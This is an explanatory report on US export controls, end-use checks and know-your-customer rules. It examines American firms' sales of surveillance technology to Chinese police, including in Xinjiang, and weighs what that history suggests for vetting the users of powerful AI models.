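# End-use checks on surveillance exports to China, and what they suggest for vetting users of powerful AI models

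## How export controls, end-use checks and customer checks work

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical know-how may leave a country, where they may go and who may receive them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of items with both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most exports don't need a licence. When the EAR require one, the seller must get it from BIS before shipping.

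American firms supplied much of the technology behind China's Golden Shield, a programme planned since the 1990s to digitise police work, including through databases on individuals and surveillance of the internet. People disagree about whether this history shows that checks on buyers do not work or that the law barely required any. The disagreement now matters for AI because proposals to make AI suppliers vet their users borrow from export officials' checks on what buyers do with products and banks' checks on who their customers are.

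### Controls on items and controls on users

A sale can need a licence because of the product itself. BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code, a technical description and one or more reasons for control. The exporter finds the entry that fits the product and checks whether those reasons require a licence for the destination country. The most advanced AI chips, for instance, need a licence for China whoever the buyer is. Products that match no entry are labelled EAR99 and usually don't need a licence.

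A sale can also need a licence because of the end user (the person abroad who finally uses the item) or the end use (what that person does with it). The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes in *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance* that these controls can apply even to EAR99 goods. An ordinary office computer may therefore need a licence for one customer but not for another.

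Some user controls apply to named organisations. The Entity List, kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covers foreign organisations and a few addresses listed without a name. Specified exports to them need a licence, in addition to any the control list requires. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which to list. BIS says the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an organisation is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, or may come to do so. Exporters can easily check the list by comparing its names with those in the deal.

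Other user controls describe a type of customer and leave the exporter to identify who fits. The military end-user rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended to military end users in China from 29 June 2020, matters for police sales. Under BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), military end users include armed forces, intelligence organisations and national police. An exporter needs a licence to sell them any product on a special list, even for an entirely civilian purpose, and BIS starts from a presumption of refusal.

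### What a seller has to know

The military end-user rule applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" that the goods are going to a military end user, and several other use-based controls also require knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines knowledge of a circumstance to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials may infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them.

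This standard has been in the EAR since 1996, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law-school blog. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not" and judging exporters by what a reasonable person would have known. The current definition still uses "high probability". An exporter who thinks it slightly more likely than not that some servers will end up with an army would have had knowledge under the proposal but arguably doesn't under the current definition.

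Under the "Know Your Customer" guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, exporters have no duty to "go behind" what a customer tells them unless a red flag appears or a specific rule demands more. A red flag is an abnormal circumstance suggesting that the goods may be bound for a forbidden use, user or place. The guidance gives 29 examples, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated lasers, or a buyer who turns down routine installation, offers cash for something very expensive, or names a freight forwarder as the final destination. Most of the later examples concern advanced chips and the factories that make them. None of the 29 mentions police or surveillance, although BIS presents the list as illustrative.

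An exporter who sees a red flag has to ask about it and then reassess all the information. If the answers explain the red flag, the sale can go ahead. If they do not, the exporter should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a licence application. An exporter who ships anyway risks being found to have known of a violation. BIS also warns firms not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to stop customers from discussing the real end use. An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's.

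### How an end-use check runs

The government also makes its own checks, which BIS calls end-use checks. A pre-licence check establishes whether the proposed end user is genuine before the goods ship. A post-shipment verification establishes whether the goods are where they should be and are being used as the buyer promised. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined controls on Russia and Belarus, describes the procedure in detail.

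An end-use check begins with a compliance specialist, who searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky transactions and proposes which to check. The specialist then tries to get the paperwork from the exporter: the licence with its conditions, the export declaration, the invoice or purchase order, the waybill, and perhaps a picture of the product. The foreign company, its government, or both receive notice of the visit, which the US embassy helps to arrange.

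Next, an export control officer, one of a small number BIS posts around the world, visits the site. Sometimes a special agent or a visiting team goes instead. The officer checks whether the end user can account for the goods and is using them as intended, collects evidence such as photographs, and recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the end user is complying with the licence and the regulations. "Unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation, such as goods that have gone to somebody else. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company refused to cooperate or had no office at its stated address. A supervisor makes the final decision.

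After an unfavourable rating, the specialist must put the parties on an internal watch list, so that their later licence applications are screened more closely. The specialist must also open an investigative lead, which can become an administrative or criminal case. After an unverified rating, the parties also go on the watch list. The specialist may then nominate them for the Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose good faith BIS could not confirm, but none of these measures recovers the goods.

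Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, 544 ended favourably, 38 unfavourably and 94 unverified. These ratings are weaker evidence than they appear. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 checks and found that specialists had left shipping records or site evidence out of the case system in 111 of them, so supervisors often based their decisions on a trip summary. Officers also check less than 1 percent of exports each year.

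### What a bank does

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking. Many countries require banks to vet customers and report suspicious transactions to fight money laundering and terrorist financing (Allison and Triolo, 2024, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*). Before opening an account, the bank verifies the customer's identity against documents or databases. If the customer is a company, the bank also identifies its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it, even if other names appear on the paperwork). US rules generally count anyone who owns at least a quarter of the equity, plus one person who runs the company.

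The bank then asks what the account is for, so that it knows what activity to expect. A dental practice, for example, should receive many modest payments from patients and insurers, and pay rent, wages and suppliers. The bank monitors the account for as long as it stays open. If large transfers start to arrive from an overseas shell company and leave again the same day, the bank looks for an explanation. If it finds none, it files a suspicious-activity report with the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, and is not allowed to tell the customer. The report does not by itself freeze the account, and the bank may keep the customer or close the account.

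A bank must always verify who its customer is, while an exporter who sees no red flag may take the customer's word. There is a similar gap in checks on ownership. In September 2025, BIS added a red flag that requires exporters who know of a restricted part-owner to determine the size of the stake, but it suspended this for a year in November.

The two systems overlap. BIS advises banks to screen customers against its restricted-party lists. BIS and FinCEN also told banks in a joint notice to watch for supposedly civilian buyers whose address is a military facility, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and BIS Expand SAR Guidance for Export Control Evasion*.

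### One sale through both systems

In a hypothetical sale in 2026, an American manufacturer has an order for 200 servers from a systems integrator in a Chinese provincial capital. The integrator will install them in the provincial police bureau's data centre. The servers contain no advanced AI chips and fall under entry 4A994 of the control list, a category for fairly ordinary computers. This item-based control does not by itself require a licence to export them to China.

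The manufacturer then screens the names of the parties to the sale. If the police bureau or the integrator were on the Entity List, the manufacturer would need a licence from BIS to proceed. Suppose neither is listed.

The next rule, on military end users, covers the sale if the manufacturer knows who the customer is. BIS said in its 2021 answers that national police authority in China extends from the ministry to all subordinate bureaus, so a provincial bureau counts. The rule's product list, *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744* (CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy), includes computers of this type above 0.5 weighted teraflops, a measure of calculating speed, and these servers exceed that threshold. The manufacturer therefore needs a licence, even if the police want the machines only for payroll, and should expect a refusal.

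In 2019 this rule did not yet cover military end users in China. When BIS first explained the 2020 version, it generally read "national police" as excluding provincial and municipal forces, as the law firm Steptoe recorded in *BIS Issues New FAQs Regarding the Expansion of the Military End Use*.

Now suppose the integrator orders for "government customers" and gives its own warehouse as the delivery address. A middleman that sells to many kinds of buyers is not a military end user merely because some of its buyers are. The manufacturer can ship if it has no knowledge of where these servers are going and there is no red flag. If the integrator is evasive when asked about the final customer, that is a red flag, and the manufacturer has to pursue it. If a sales manager has already read the police tender, the company probably has that knowledge. If the manager suggests leaving the police bureau's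 name off the order, the company has blinded itself, which BIS would usually treat as an aggravating factor.

A government visit might add little. If BIS did grant a licence for "police information systems", an officer who visited beforehand would find a real police bureau. An officer who visited afterwards would find 200 servers running police information systems and rate the check favourable. The officer could not easily tell from looking at the servers whether the databases held parking fines or files on dissidents, and would depend on what the hosts chose to show. More fundamentally, an end-use check compares a buyer's statement with the facts, so a buyer who has been candid about the intended use passes even if that use is itself the problem.

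The banks would probably let the sale through as well. The American bank's customer is the manufacturer, and a computer company is expected to receive money for computers. The integrator is the customer's customer, and the police bureau is one step further removed. The integrator's bank knows more, but it is in China and has little reason to object to a sale to the Chinese police. A match with a restricted-party list could hold up the payment, and an odd payment route could lead to a suspicious-activity report, but an honest transfer from a properly registered integrator would cause neither a delay nor a report.

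### Servers, APIs and downloaded weights

Once the servers arrive, the manufacturer ordinarily cannot see what runs on them or switch them off. It may hear from the buyer again if the buyer wants repairs or upgrades, and BIS treats some service requests as red flags, such as a request to maintain a machine that somebody has altered for a more advanced use that needs a licence. A buyer with its own technicians can avoid making these requests by doing the work itself.

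Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, contrast exporting AI chips with renting out time on them through the cloud. Nobody can take back an exported chip or control its use. A cloud company knows how much computing each customer uses and can cut the customer off at any time.

A model behind an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends it requests, also stays with its supplier. Requests go to computers run by the provider or its cloud partner, and only the answers go back to the customer. Whether this counts as an export in law is a separate question. The provider can therefore record a use as it happens, refuse it or close the account. This makes the provider more like a bank than a server manufacturer, because it has a continuing relationship with the customer and can compare the customer's conduct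 with what they said at the start. The provider's systems also receive the content of requests, whereas Egan and Heim's cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses but not its purpose. The provider still has to recognise harmful requests, and it cannot take back an answer it has already given.

Downloadable model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are like an exported server in that the buyer can use them without the supplier. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model, and closing their account does not stop them. Weights are harder to track than servers. An officer can count the machines in a data centre, but no inspection could prove that a buyer had not shared a file, because a perfect copy can be made while the original stays in place. In a red flag for cloud companies that help certain foreign customers train advanced models, the Bureau of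 Industry and Security warns of a substantial risk that weights, because they are digital, will cross a border without the required licence.

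## What American firms sold to Chinese police, and what they knew

Requiring American firms to ask more questions about their buyers might have kept their technology away from Chinese police if the firms knew little about how it would be used. But if they already knew that police would use it against particular groups, they would have learned nothing new by asking, and only the law or their own policies could have stopped the sale.

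### The Golden Shield and the Great Firewall

China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, proposed the Golden Shield in 1998, according to *China's Surveillance State* (Weber and Ververis, 2021). In the first phase, which ended in 2006, the ministry built a network linking its offices with those of provinces and cities. It also set up eight national databases covering subjects such as the general population, border crossings, drivers and their vehicles, fugitives and known offenders. The second phase began in 2008 or 2009 and was meant to let national, provincial and city offices share their data. It was also meant to add the Police Geographic Information System, a mapping system that officers can use to follow vehicles and people and look for connections between them. Later "safe city" projects added face-recognition cameras, number-plate readers and records from hotels and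 shops.

The Great Firewall is the set of laws and equipment China uses to filter the internet. It blocks certain foreign websites, such as those of some newspapers, and breaks connections that contain forbidden words. The Golden Shield is a different system, which gives police information about people, such as their hotel bookings in Beijing.

Many accounts blur the line between the firewall and the Golden Shield. Weber and Ververis treat the firewall as one part of the Golden Shield, while *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong members* (Sherman, 2026) calls the whole Golden Shield an "internet censorship effort". The difference matters for judging a supplier because equipment that blocks websites keeps people from reading things, whereas a database that connects a name to a phone, a hotel and a list of relatives helps officers find and detain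 a person. Most of the evidence about American firms concerns police databases and the tools for searching them.

### The Associated Press investigation

The fullest account of these sales comes from the Associated Press (AP). Kang (2025), in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, concluded that American firms had "to a large degree designed and built" the surveillance state over 25 years. These firms sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance companies. German, Japanese and Korean firms sold to the same buyers, but on a much smaller scale.

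The Associated Press' *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role in China's digital police state* describes a three-year investigation. The reporters started with more than 20,000 internal emails and a large database from Landasoft, a Shanghai company that sold policing software in Xinjiang, the region in China's far west where most Uyghurs live. The freelance journalist Yael Grauer had obtained both. A second leak contained thousands of pages of classified blueprints and accounting ledgers from Huadi, a state-owned defence contractor and a partner of IBM. A whistleblower took these documents out of China, and an intermediary gave them to the reporters.

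The reporters also gathered hundreds of brochures, presentations and social media posts, and obtained over 4,000 procurement bids from the magazine ChinaFile. They interviewed more than 100 people, including engineers, executives, officials and police officers.

They checked the Landasoft material by looking up phone numbers from the emails and comparing the contents with public records. Chinese company filings confirmed, for instance, that Landasoft had been an IBM reseller. Three outside experts judged the Huadi documents authentic. One of them, Conor Healy of the surveillance research publication IPVM, had read hundreds of similar government documents and thought it "effectively inconceivable" that these were not genuine.

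These checks are good evidence that the documents are real, but they don't show how complete the leaks are. The people who supplied the documents remain anonymous, as do many of the interviewees. Even a genuine blueprint shows only what was planned. A contract, a ledger entry or a witness is needed to show that the police bought what it described, and the reporters had all three for some of the systems.

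The Intercept's *Millions of Leaked Police Files Detail Suffocating Surveillance of China's Uyghur Minority* (2021) had already described a 52-gigabyte police database from Ürümqi, Xinjiang's capital, that appeared to run on Landasoft's software. Weber and Ververis had found American products in public police tenders four years before AP published.

### Evidence that a sale took place

The leaked accounting ledger is the most direct evidence of sales. Kang reports that it lists tens of millions of dollars in purchases from companies including IBM, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft for upgrades to the Golden Shield. The reporters learned from the blueprints that IBM, Oracle and Esri, a Californian maker of mapping software, sold hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of software for the police mapping system in 2009.

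Esri denied involvement but did not respond to specific examples, and Oracle did not comment on the record. Microsoft said it had found no sign of knowingly selling to the police or the military for the upgrades, which does not rule out sales through a third party. IBM described any dealings it may have had with Chinese government agencies as "old, stale interactions".

Tenders are weaker evidence of sales than a ledger. Weber and Ververis cite a 2020 document in which the Beijing police list Cisco cards that can monitor network traffic, IBM servers, Windows 2003 servers and Oracle Database 10g. Because these products are so old, the list shows what the police were still using in 2020, but not that anyone had sold it to them recently. In a 2017 tender, the police in Luoyang asked only that a new system be compatible with Oracle, Microsoft and IBM products. The airport police in Ürümqi bought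 equipment with Intel processors in 2020, but a Chinese dealer could have supplied it without Intel knowing about the buyer.

Witness accounts have similar limits. Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher in Ürümqi, told Kang that officials made her collect information on her neighbours. She saw the logos of Oracle, Microsoft and Intel on the screens at the district office. Her account is evidence that the system used these companies' products, and the reporters found other evidence of all three companies' products in Xinjiang's policing and data systems. But her account does not show who sold the products or what the seller was told.

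### Evidence that the seller knew police were the customer

Marketing material is much better evidence of what a company knew, because the company wrote it. The examples below come from the Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation* and from Kang.

| Company | What it did | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Seagate | In 2022 it advertised hard drives "tailor made" for AI video systems with which police could "control key persons". | It follows all relevant laws where it operates. |
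| Western Digital | In 2024 it promoted its partnership with the camera maker Uniview at a police trade expo, months before the US government sanctioned Uniview. | It follows all relevant laws where it operates. |
| Dell | In 2016 it said its services had helped internet police in "cracking down on rumormongers". | It carries out "rigorous due diligence" to comply with US export controls. |
| VMware | In 2014 it said internet police in cities across China used its software. | Its present owner, Broadcom, did not comment on the record. |
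| HP | In 2013 it said it had sold police "digital fencing", which raises an alert when a listed person leaves an area. | None. |
| Nvidia | In a post from 2013 or later it said a Chinese police institute used its chips for surveillance research. | It does not work with Chinese police now. It did not address the past. |

These companies cannot easily claim they did not know police might use their products. Seagate's advertisement used the term "key persons", which is what the authorities call blacklisted people whose movements they restrict, so its writer was probably familiar with how Chinese police work.

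Advertisements have limits as evidence too. Seagate's does not prove that any police force bought the drives, and Dell may have exaggerated its own importance. A post by a marketing team in Shanghai does not prove that the head office in Texas or California knew about it, though under the export rules an employee's knowledge can count as the company's. Chinese police also direct traffic and look for stolen cars, so a firm could know it was selling to police without knowing that its product would help suppress anyone.

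### Evidence that the seller knew whom the police would target

Riots in Xinjiang killed hundreds of people in July 2009. Officials concluded that police had missed the warning signs because they could not identify the Uyghurs whom the state considered separatists, terrorists or religious extremists. The next month, IBM published a pamphlet for Chinese officials. Kang reports that the pamphlet cited the riots and offered technology to "ensure urban safety and stability".

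So IBM knew which event its customers had in mind, and could have guessed which people they would watch more closely. But the quoted passages do not name Uyghurs, and most governments would want to prevent a riot that killed hundreds. The pamphlet is strong evidence that IBM was selling technology for policing political unrest as well as ordinary crime, but weaker evidence that it expected the police to treat a whole ethnic group as suspects.

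Kang reports that IBM worked with Huadi in 2009 on national intelligence systems for the military and the Ministry of State Security, China's secret police. One Huadi blueprint lists "Consolidate Communist Party rule" as an aim and describes databases to track hundreds of thousands of people online. Huadi wrote those words, so they are evidence of what IBM knew only if IBM's staff saw them, as partners in the design probably would have.

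IBM answered that any misuse today would be outside its control and "was not contemplated by IBM decades ago". IBM says it suspended business with Huadi in 2019, which is hard to reconcile with the description of the relationship as old and stale. Weber and Ververis found a 2018 post by IBM Hong Kong announcing that Aisino, Huadi's parent company and a major contributor to the Golden Shield's design, would resell IBM systems.

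In 2019, when the mass detentions in Xinjiang were well under way, Dell used its official account on the Chinese social media platform WeChat to promote a "military-grade" AI laptop for police, which it was selling with the surveillance firm Yitu. The advertised features included "all-race recognition". The phrase could mean that the software recognised faces equally well whatever the person's race, or that it sorted faces by race, which would be far more damaging.

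Dell's later sales are harder to explain away. The reporters found that as late as 2022, Dell and VMware, then its subsidiary, sold cloud software and storage to police in Tibet and Xinjiang and to organisations that supplied those police with data. By then, the repression there had been widely reported. Dell's answer about due diligence concerns its compliance with export controls, not what it knew.

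The biotechnology company Thermo Fisher advertised DNA kits for China's national police database as "designed" for the Chinese population, including "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans", until the reporters contacted it in August 2025. It replied that the kits are meant to work across diverse populations and cannot tell specific ethnic groups apart.

That reply plausibly explains the wording, since a forensic DNA kit has to work on everyone whose samples a laboratory might receive, and its maker would want to say so. But the website also featured the work of a Chinese police researcher who had spoken at a 2016 conference about using the company's kits to identify Uyghur and Manchu populations. So the company had at least publicised a scientist who hoped to use the kits for something it says they can't do. Thermo Fisher stopped selling the kits in Xinjiang in 2021 and in Tibet in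 2024, but still promotes them to police elsewhere in China.

There is similar evidence about Cisco, which said in 2008 that its products could identify over 90 percent of online material from Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. Cisco disputes the allegations against it. Sherman reports that the US Supreme Court ended a lawsuit over them in June 2026.

### Evidence that the seller adapted its product

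A company that sells the same hard drive to everyone can say that it has no reason to study each buyer. This defence gets weaker when the company changes a product for a buyer or develops one with them, because it then has to learn what the buyer needs.

Intel worked with Hisign, a Chinese fingerprinting company that sold to the Xinjiang police, to make Hisign's fingerprint readers more effective. Intel said in 2019 marketing material that a municipal police bureau had tested the new reader in real conditions. The Associated Press does not say the bureau was in Xinjiang, so the example shows that Intel helped adapt the reader for police, but it does not show that this work was for the crackdown in Xinjiang. Intel said it has had no technical engagement with Hisign since 2024 and would "act swiftly" on any credible report of misuse.

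Nvidia and Intel also worked with China's three largest surveillance companies to add AI to camera systems, which police used across China, including in Xinjiang and Tibet. US sanctions ended those partnerships, but Nvidia continued to work with other surveillance companies. In 2022 it posted that two Chinese firms, Watrix and GEOAI, used its chips to train patrol drones and systems that recognise people by their walk. Nvidia told the reporters that these relationships had ended and that it makes no surveillance systems or software itself. A chip maker may help a customer run AI software faster without designing the functions that pick out people, but Nvidia knew how these firms used its chips, since its own post described it.

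If the Huadi papers are right, IBM went furthest, because it helped design the systems themselves, including China's national fingerprint database. According to Kang, IBM said it never sold the Chinese government "fingerprinting-specific product or technology" that was "in violation of US law". IBM thus denied only illegal sales, which leaves open whether it sold such products legally.

### From IBM's i2 to the Xinjiang police

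Analysts use a program called i2 to search large sets of records for links between people, such as phone calls. IBM bought i2 in 2011 and licensed Landasoft to sell it to Chinese police. Leaked emails and marketing posts show that IBM's agents sold it to the Ministry of State Security and to several police forces, including Xinjiang's.

IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and banned sales to the Xinjiang and Tibet police the following year. It also says that its records show no sale of i2 to the Xinjiang police and that it knew of no dealings between Landasoft and those police. All of this could be true even if the emails are accurate. When a company sells through a reseller, its books may record only the reseller, and it won't necessarily learn the next buyer's name unless it asks.

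Landasoft then brought out its own software, which it had copied from i2. "The platform is developed based on i2", a project manager wrote in one of the leaked emails. Nureli Abliz, an engineer who worked for the Xinjiang government, saw Landasoft's stand at a closed exhibition in April 2015. That autumn, after IBM had ended the partnership, Landasoft signed contracts with the Xinjiang police.

Kang reports that during the mass detentions that began in late 2016, the software police used combined data about each resident into a file and added labels such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". Administrators questioned people, calculated risk scores and decided whom to detain. In one week of 2017, the regional policing platform, known as IJOP, flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and most of them were detained. Kang reports that Landasoft's software powered this platform, while The Intercept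 describes IJOP as a government system that appears in the files of the Landasoft database. The evidence that police used Landasoft's software is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much of IJOP the company built.

Police also searched phones for files on a long list of forbidden material. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) compared that list, from the leak The Intercept had obtained, with files on about 1,400 phones in Ürümqi and found matches for over 1,000 different files. About 57 percent of these appeared to be common Islamic religious material, such as readings from the Quran.

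In 2018, while the detentions continued, Landasoft opened accounts with the cloud services Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. Its emails show that it hoped to offer more cloud products to police. Amazon said Landasoft had "consumed very limited cloud services for a brief period", and not for the software in the Xinjiang crackdown. Microsoft said Landasoft had signed up through a self-service portal, since closed, and that its data had been deleted. Customers can use such a portal without talking to a salesperson, so it may be that nobody at Microsoft asked what Landasoft's business was.

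IBM kept promoting i2 in other parts of China and held a conference about it in Beijing in 2018. In a presentation that seems to be from the same year, IBM said internet police in Shanghai and Guangzhou were using the software. Its restrictions on police sales applied to two regions, and Landasoft had shown how easily the program's design could spread from one region to another.

### Possible but unproven violations

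This evidence does not establish that any company broke the law. Four practising lawyers told Kang that sales like these might have violated at least the spirit of US export law, and possibly its letter. The companies denied it. Raj Bhala, a trade law professor at the University of Kansas, said the issues fell in "the kind of gray area that we put in exams". Without referring to any one firm, he thought there were possible violations, but he stressed the word "possible" and wanted more facts.

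For each sale, a lawyer would need to know which product the company shipped, how the rules classified it on that date, where it went, and what the company knew about the user. The published evidence rarely includes all four. The ledger documents purchases well but contains little about what the sellers believed, while the advertisements show what a company knew about the police without identifying a shipment.

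IBM and the other companies that replied said they had obeyed all the relevant laws, sanctions and export controls. They may well be right, since sanctions experts told Kang that the laws have large loopholes. A company could have known a lot about its customer without breaking any rule.

### What police could have done without American suppliers

Valentin Weber, who co-wrote the 2021 study of police tenders, told Kang that "everything was built on American tech" and that China's own capability had been "close to zero". Weber and Ververis were more cautious in their earlier study. They called American products crucial to the police but found it "difficult to assess" what share of police hardware and software was American.

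They give one case where stopping sales might have hurt the police. In 2015 the police in Zhongshan, in southern China, specified Intel processors, Nvidia graphics cards and Windows 7 for a command centre. Weber and Ververis argue that losing these suppliers would have cost the police money and denied them the most advanced equipment. Switching probably would have cost money, but the police could have run a command centre with something else, since the graphics card was a GeForce 605, a basic model for ordinary computers.

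The argument for American influence is stronger for software and for the early years. Engineers told Kang that police in Xinjiang preferred Chinese hardware but found foreign software irreplaceable, because it performed better and worked with the American systems they already had. Earlier sales had therefore created part of the demand for later ones. If American firms had refused to sell in 2009, Chinese police might have started with weaker databases and spent years improving them, or bought from the German, Japanese and Korean firms that were also in the market. Chinese companies already had some ability of their own, since Aisino was contributing to the Golden Shield's overall design, but we can't know from any document how quickly they would have caught up.

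By the 2020s a refusal to sell would have mattered less. Kondi (2026) examined surveillance purchases in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong in *Monitoring the Frontier*, a study for the research organisation C4ADS. The study drew on more than 300,000 procurement records, according to Tatlow and Feng (2026) in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*. Kondi found that police now buy largely through Chinese distributors, above all the three big telecoms companies, and that Chinese firms such as Hikvision and Uniview make much of the equipment. According to Kondi, China built this capacity with the help of Western technology and partnerships, and foreign companies are still part of the supply chain. But the records cover recent buying, so they cannot show what would have happened without the earlier sales.

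Much of the surveillance also depended on people. Xinjiang recruited nearly 100,000 officers to knock on doors and collect names, fingerprints and face scans. The Intercept's files include weekly reports from neighbourhood informants, notes on home visits, and records of more than two million checkpoint stops in and around Ürümqi over two years. Technology helped officers use this information, but it often worked badly. Cameras misidentified people, and Landasoft's software once wrongly marked hundreds of people as high-risk, so its engineers had to fix the bug urgently before those people could go free.

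Sidik and five former officers and administrators told Kang that officials also set quotas for arrests. With worse software, police under a quota might have detained just as many people, though probably not the same ones.

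## Three views of what the case means for AI access

American companies sold technology to Chinese police for years, and several knew who the customer was. People who worry about AI access (who may use a powerful model, and on what terms) could draw different lessons from this. Perhaps nobody should rely on suppliers to check their own customers. Or perhaps the law required so little of suppliers that we don't yet know whether checks work. Some critics would stop sorting AI users by who they are and focus instead on limiting what a model will do for anyone.

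Few people have argued directly from surveillance exports to AI. The clearest exception is *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026), from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. It compares AI access with the trade in spyware. AP's *U.S. Government Helped U.S. Firms Sell Tech Used for Surveillance in China* (October 2025) deals more closely with the Golden Shield. It covers both sales to Chinese police and Chinese companies' use of rented American chips, and traces both to loopholes that Congress had left open.

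Most others who hold these views write about either surveillance exports or AI access, not both. Rights groups discuss surveillance equipment, while AI researchers take their examples from banks and chip exports. Most of these writers have therefore not extended arguments about police servers to AI models, and they might not endorse doing so.

### Supplier checks will fail again

The pessimistic argument has four premises:

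1. The company that checks a customer makes money if the sale goes ahead.
2. Resellers and subsidiaries stand between the company and the person who uses the product.
3. Governments want the exports, so they write weak rules and rarely enforce them.
4. AI companies sell under the same conditions.

The conclusion is that checks on AI users will let through the very customers they exist to stop.

Profit gives a supplier a reason not to ask questions. A sales manager who asks a police bureau how it will use its new servers may lose the order, while the harm from not asking falls on the people the police later detain. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), in a briefing for investors in spyware, lists the assurances sellers usually give, which are that they sell only to democracies, obey local laws and cannot see users' data. It calls these "reputational cover, not risk controls".

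The point about resellers applies even to honest sellers. In 2011 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, proposed that sellers of surveillance equipment be required to know their customers. The security blog Errata Security (2015) objected that the requirement would break most companies' sales channels, because companies rely on middlemen to reach markets they could not otherwise enter. The blog also described a small internet provider that wants a product to defend itself against its own government. The product inspects traffic just as surveillance equipment does, and the provider has no way to prove that it isn't a front for that government. The blog was arguing against the requirement, but its argument also suggests that an honest seller who tried hard to comply would often fail.

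The Atlantic Council's comparison with spyware concerns the same difficulty. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to add spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which they restrict exports of arms and of technology with both civilian and military uses. Some countries never joined and others enforced the rules loosely, so spyware companies set up subsidiaries wherever the rules were weaker. The Atlantic Council sees the same pattern in AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* that the two companies lawfully supply the Singapore subsidiaries of three Chinese companies that the Pentagon has blacklisted. But the comparison is imperfect, because the spyware sellers themselves moved abroad to escape the rules and wanted the deals to go through. The buyer is the one going through another country in the AI cases, and an AI company that suspects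 something can still refuse.

The US Commerce Department houses both the bureau that controls exports and the Commercial Service, which promotes them. AP found that the Commercial Service spent more than a decade introducing American vendors to Chinese security agencies. In 2007 the department ran a $35 webinar on selling to the Chinese security market. Zhou Fengsuo, a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and now a US citizen, told AP that Washington has put off acting because of profit.

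Pessimists can point to similar behaviour over AI. Lawmakers tried four times in about a year to stop Chinese companies from renting chips that they are not allowed to buy. More than 100 lobbyists weighed in, and all four attempts failed. In August 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell advanced chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, which gave the government a financial stake in the sales. Four Democratic senators later accused Trump of giving up export controls in trade talks, according to *Wyden, Schumer, Warren, and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office.

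The pessimists' best evidence that the problem goes beyond weak US rules comes from Europe. Europe requires risk assessments of customers before a sale, yet at least six EU countries sold surveillance technology to more than two dozen countries with records of abuse, according to The Star's *Europe exports spyware to human rights abusers, watchdog says* (2026). Ben Wagner, a technology-policy scholar, had already warned of this kind of failure in *Whose Politics?* (2021), which lists "the performance of human rights" and "export control havens" among the problems of controlling dual-use technology.

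Europe is an awkward example, though, because the source of the figures, Human Rights Watch (2026), finds the rules too weak. EU governments only have to "consider" a destination's human rights record. Human Rights Watch wants the EU to demand more due diligence and block risky exports.

Hardly any of the people who supply these premises accept the whole conclusion. Errata Security probably comes closest. The Atlantic Council agrees with the pessimists about what went wrong, but says explicitly that it does not want to abandon export controls on AI. It would instead extend ownership checks to every reseller and business customer in the chain, and track executives and owners as they move to new companies.

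### Checks were hardly tried

The people who want more checking reason like this:

1. The law did not cover most ordinary servers and software, so a company could sell them to police whatever it knew.
2. A check cannot stop a sale if every possible answer permits the sale.
3. Companies do check their customers when the law clearly tells them to and punishes those who don't.
4. An AI provider keeps the model on its own or a partner's computers, so it can watch how a customer uses it and end the service.

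They conclude that a clear legal duty on AI providers would work better than export controls on goods did.

In August 2026, six members of Congress from both parties wrote to the Commerce Secretary that it was still legal to sell Chinese intelligence agencies goods that need no licence for other reasons, even when the seller knows the agencies will use them to gather intelligence (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026). If that is right, even a perfect customer check would not have stopped such sales.

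The members want BIS to require a licence for dealings with intelligence and security agencies in any country outside a list of trusted ones. They also want foreign surveillance companies to swear to their American suppliers that they have no such agencies as clients. BIS proposed narrower rules in 2024. In joint comments published by Human Rights Watch (2024), ten rights groups welcomed much of that proposal and asked BIS to apply it to more countries. Earlier joint recommendations, hosted by the think tank New America, called for clear know-your-customer policies and for checks after the sale.

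EFF's *How Technology Companies Can Avoid Being "Repression's Little Helper"* proposes rules that would require far more of sellers than BIS does. Every company that sells surveillance technology to a government would have to investigate before and during the sale, even without a red flag. It would review the customer's statements and technical requests, the country's surveillance laws, and reports on the country's human rights record, and it would have to refuse the sale if abuse were reasonably foreseeable.

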